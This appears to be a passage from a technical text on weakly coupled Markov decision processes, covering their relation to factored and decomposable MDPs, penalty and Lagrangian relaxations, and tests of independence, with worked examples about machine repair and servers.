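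The last column can vary independently of the others. In *Integer programming for weakly coupled stochastic dynamic programs with partial information*, Cohen and Parmentier (2020) keep the separate transitions, additive reward and linking constraints of a weakly coupled MDP but hide the states. In their main example, an airline can maintain at most $K$ of an aeroplane's parts at each stop and knows each part's wear only from noisy sensor scores. For problems with 20 components of five states each, they found policies within 10 percent of the optimum.

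### Weakly coupled MDPs as factored MDPs

A weakly coupled MDP has the transitions of a factored MDP in which each component's next state depends only on that component's current state and action. The factored transition formula omits only the limits on joint actions.

Poupart and colleagues define weakly coupled MDPs as a class of factored MDPs, recognisable by tracing the parents of the variables in each reward term. A ring fails this test, as described earlier, but a star in which one server affects 20 clients passes, because tracing back from any client reaches only that client and the server. Each client's subtask therefore has four joint states, while the whole network has about 2.1 million. The server is part of the common core, Poupart and colleagues' term for the variables that several subtasks share. The star is not weakly coupled under the budget definition, because the clients'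 transitions depend on the server.

In Poupart and colleagues' example, many tasks share a few resources, such as machines that wear out with use. Each subtask contains one task and the condition of every machine. With ten tasks and three machines, each described by one yes-or-no variable, a subtask has 16 states and the whole problem has 8,192.

The subtasks' value functions are natural candidates for the basis functions that a factored planner can use in its approximate linear program. Suppose the best plan is to put all the machines on task 1, which takes three steps, and then on task 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the plan is worth about $V_1 + 0.9^3\,V_2 = V_1 + 0.729\,V_2$, which is a weighted sum of basis functions. If tasks appear and disappear at random, the best weights depend on which tasks are active. Poupart and colleagues therefore use a decision tree to choose different weights in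 different parts of the state space.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

One way to remove a linking constraint is to allow every joint action but subtract a penalty $M$ from the reward whenever an action breaks the limit. If the total reward per step lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the optimal policies stay the same for any

$$M > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

because one violation then costs more than the difference between the best and worst possible futures.

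For the two machines that share one technician, with a repair cost of 0.4 and $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards lie between −0.8 and 2, so any penalty above 28 is large enough. A penalty of 0.76 also works, because repairing both machines at once when both are down would raise the value only from 14.32 to 15.07.

In this sense, Chakraborty and colleagues had some reason to describe weakly coupled MDPs as coupled through the reward. But the new reward is no longer additive. The rewards for repairing both machines and repairing neither sum to $-0.8 - M$, while those for the two single repairs sum to $-0.8$, so the additivity check fails by $M$.

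The penalty can also be awkward to write as a sum of small terms. With ten machines and a limit of three repairs, pairwise terms are not enough. Their sum, averaged over all orderings of the machines, would be a quadratic function of the number of repairs, and a quadratic that is zero at 0, 1, 2 and 3 is zero everywhere. Terms for groups of four machines work, but there are 210 such groups. A price on repairs splits into one term per machine because it applies to every repair, not just those above the limit.

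Requiring the limit to hold only on average relaxes the problem rather than translating it into another model. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) applies this relaxation to routing customers to pools of servers with fixed capacities, where a modified version of the relaxed policy matched or outperformed existing methods.

### Listing the allowed combinations

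A planner can also replace local actions under a limit with one global action by listing every allowed combination. Choosing three machines out of ten gives 120 combinations, but choosing ten out of a hundred gives 17 trillion.

The list makes any method that goes through the actions one by one impractical, such as the linear program for the single administrator. It does not make the transition probabilities harder to store, because a machine's probabilities depend only on whether that machine is in the chosen combination. Mišić (2016), in *Data, Models and Decisions for Large-Scale Stochastic Optimization Problems*, warns of the same problem in bandits. If exactly one of $M$ arms must be active, there are $M$ global actions, but if up to $K$ arms may be active, the number can grow exponentially.

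### Copying a global action

The reverse translation starts from a decomposable MDP, which has separate components and an additive reward but one global action. *Decomposable Markov Decision Processes* (Bertsimas and Mišić, 2016) develops an approximate method for this class. Some global actions have no natural local parts. For example, if the only choice is to stop the whole process or let it continue, no component can stop alone.

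Mišić nevertheless converts every such problem into a weakly coupled MDP:

1. Make a small MDP for each component, with that component's states.
2. Let each small MDP choose from the full list of global actions.
3. Add linking constraints that require all the choices to be equal, so that $a^1 = a^2 = \dots = a^M$.

Cohen and Parmentier use the same construction to show that the two frameworks are equivalent, even when the states are hidden. In an early example of such a constraint, Singh and Cohn's agent makes one move for both the predator task and the food task.

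Lagrangian relaxation then works through transfers between components. Suppose a firm must either sell two assets together or keep both, and selling gains 5 on the first and loses 3 on the second. If each asset is considered separately, the best choices are to sell the first and keep the second, which the firm cannot do. But if selling also transfers 4 from the first asset's account to the second's, it is worth 1 to each. Selling is then the best choice for both assets, and the total of 2 is the true optimum.

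These translations preserve the problem but can change how tight a relaxation is. In the earlier example, a technician has ten hours and three jobs, which take 6, 5 and 5 hours and are worth 7, 5 and 5. A price on hours gives an upper bound of 11, as if the technician could do the longest job and four fifths of another. Only five combinations fit into ten hours: no job, any single job, or the two shorter ones. If the planner lists these combinations as global actions and gives each job its own copy of the global action, the bound falls to 10, the optimum, because the relaxed problem can now average only over allowed combinations, and an average cannot exceed the best of them.

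Mišić proves that relaxing the copies always gives the same bound as the approximate linear program with one function per component. When resource use does not depend on the components' states, this bound is never worse than the one from a price on the resource. The programs differ greatly in size, as these figures for ten machines with two states each show:

| Program | Unknowns, at most 1 repair | Constraints, at most 1 repair | Unknowns, at most 3 repairs | Constraints, at most 3 repairs |
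|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price on repairs | 21 | 40 | 21 | 40 |
| Copies of the global action | 119 | 220 | 1,604 | 3,520 |
| Approximate linear program | 20 | 11,264 | 20 | 180,224 |

Every repair in this example uses one unit of the resource, so by Zhang's result all three bounds are equal and the price is the best choice. Copies are worth their extra size when actions use different amounts of the resource and the list of combinations is short.

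Bertsimas and Mišić's method tightens the bound further by tracking each component's probabilities separately for the first $T$ steps and combining all later steps. For the two machines that both start out down, $T = 1$ lowers the bound from 15.12 to 14.36, the same bound given by a price that changes after the first step. The method chooses the action with the largest weight in the first step, then solves the program again at the next state.

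A related result holds for continuous-time MDPs, in which changes can occur at any moment. *New Modelling and Solution Frameworks for Multiple Objectives, Decomposability and Impulsivity* (2026) proves that solutions for a whole decomposable system can be converted into solutions for its separate parts, and vice versa. The proof relies on constraints that allow only policies that decompose in the same way as the system.

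### Why states are harder to copy

Copying works for an action because the decision maker can choose the same one in every copy, but a component's next state depends on chance, so independent copies of it can diverge. Suppose each client of a server has its own copy of the server's state, and a working server keeps working at each step with probability 0.9. If the copies move independently, as a weakly coupled MDP requires, two copies that are both working now will differ at the next step with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

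Even a ring can formally be written as a weakly coupled MDP if the definition allows linking constraints that depend on the components' states. The planner chooses an assumed state for machine 4 as part of machine 5's action, and a linking constraint requires the assumption to match machine 4's true state.

However, the usual methods then become much less useful. The number of constraints grows with the number of machines, so guarantees for a fixed number of budgets no longer apply. A Lagrangian relaxation also only requires the assumptions about neighbours to be correct on average. Suppose two machines are each working with probability 0.5, independently, and the first survives with probability 0.9 beside a working neighbour and 0.5 beside a broken one. The first machine's true chance of working at the next step is $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. The relaxation allows the assumption that the neighbour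 is working exactly when the first machine is. This matches the neighbour's average of one half, but raises the first machine's calculated chance to $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$.

Merging machines that affect each other into a single component restores independence between components. Suppose a hundred machines stand in 20 racks of five, failures spread only within a rack, and one repair crew serves them all. Each rack becomes a component with $2^5 = 32$ states and 32 actions, and the crew's limit still applies to the total number of repairs. The linear program for the price has 641 unknowns and 20,480 constraints. Its size grows linearly with the number of racks but exponentially with the number of machines in each, so ten racks of ten machines give 10,241 unknowns and about 10.5 million constraints. If failures can spread between all the racks, the only merged component has $2^{100}$ states.

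### Testing the assumptions

Modellers often assume independence without testing it. According to *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics* (2025), existing methods that split a single agent's Q-function into a sum assume that the MDP separates into independent MDPs.

With a simulator that can start from any state, it is simple to test whether one machine's transitions depend on another machine's state. The test holds the first machine's state and action fixed, changes the second machine's state, and compares how often the first machine is working at the next step. Smaller effects need more runs to detect. At the usual 5 percent significance level, an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the first machine's probability of working from 0.9 to 0.5 takes about 17 runs in each condition. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 takes about 3,800.

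Ten machines have 90 ordered pairs, so at the 5 percent level four or five pairs would appear linked by chance, and a stricter threshold is needed. Changing one machine at a time can also miss an effect. If a machine fails only when both of its power supplies are down, switching off either one alone changes nothing. Repeating the test with the rest of the system in many different states is therefore better.

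A second test is whether the machines' next states are correlated when the whole present state and joint action are held fixed. If they are, the machines may have a common cause of failure, like the shared power supply described earlier. If the planner can observe that cause, the model can include it as a shared variable.

Recorded data require more care, because past decisions may have depended on the states. If technicians always serviced machine 5 when machine 4 broke down, machine 5 might seem to benefit from having a broken neighbour. The comparison should include only cases in which machine 5 was in the same state and received the same action. Even then, it can mislead if the technicians acted on information missing from the records.

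The additivity check should use the single-step reward. The long-run value can fail the check because of any of the three couplings, so a failure does not identify which one is present. The actions can be classified by which combinations are not allowed. If all of these combinations exceed some total, the limit is a budget. If changing one component's action always forces a change in the others, the action is global.

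A problem with separate transitions, an additive reward and a budget is a standard weakly coupled MDP. If agents influence one another only within small groups, merging each group into a single agent gives the same model. If the influences form a sparse network that does not divide into small groups, a factored MDP is a reasonable place to start, and the induced width indicates whether variable elimination is practical. If the transitions are separate but a few reward terms involve several agents, the methods for rovers or road maintenance may apply, depending on what the agents can observe.

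### Ignoring a weak dependence

A test may find an influence so small that a separate model still seems reasonable. Suppose each component's action depends only on its own state, and the separate model's probabilities for its next state are always within $\delta$ of the true ones in total variation distance. If the component earns between 0 and $\bar r$ per step, the error in its value is at most

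$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For policies that look at every component's state, the earlier bound for approximate factorisation applies instead.

The actual error is often smaller. For example, suppose two machines without repairs each earn 1 per step while working, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Each survives with probability 0.9 beside a working neighbour. The separate model uses a single survival rate, the average of the rates beside a working and a broken neighbour.

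| Survival beside a broken neighbour | Single rate | Estimated value of a working machine | True value, neighbour working | True value, neighbour broken | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.89 | 5.03 | 5.13 | 4.81 | 0.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 2.70 | 4.23 | 1.82 | 18 |

The estimate is off by at most 0.22 in the first row and by up to 1.53 in the second, where the bound is useless because no machine can earn more than 10.

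An error in the value matters only if it changes a decision. In the three-step repair problem from version A, repairing machine 2 added 0.2 to the value of machine 1. If the survival rate beside a broken neighbour is 0.88 instead of 0.5, the repair adds only $0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 0.018$. An operator who ignores this effect makes the wrong decision only if the repair costs between about 1.90 and 1.92.

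Small effects can still add up. If a broken server has this effect on each of 20 working clients, repairing it adds about 0.35 to their combined value. The server's own expected earnings are 1.9, so the repair is worth 2.25 in total. An operator who ignored the clients would value it at only 1.9 and would instead choose an isolated machine whose repair is worth 2. A modeller deciding whether to drop weak links therefore needs to add up each component's effects on all the others.
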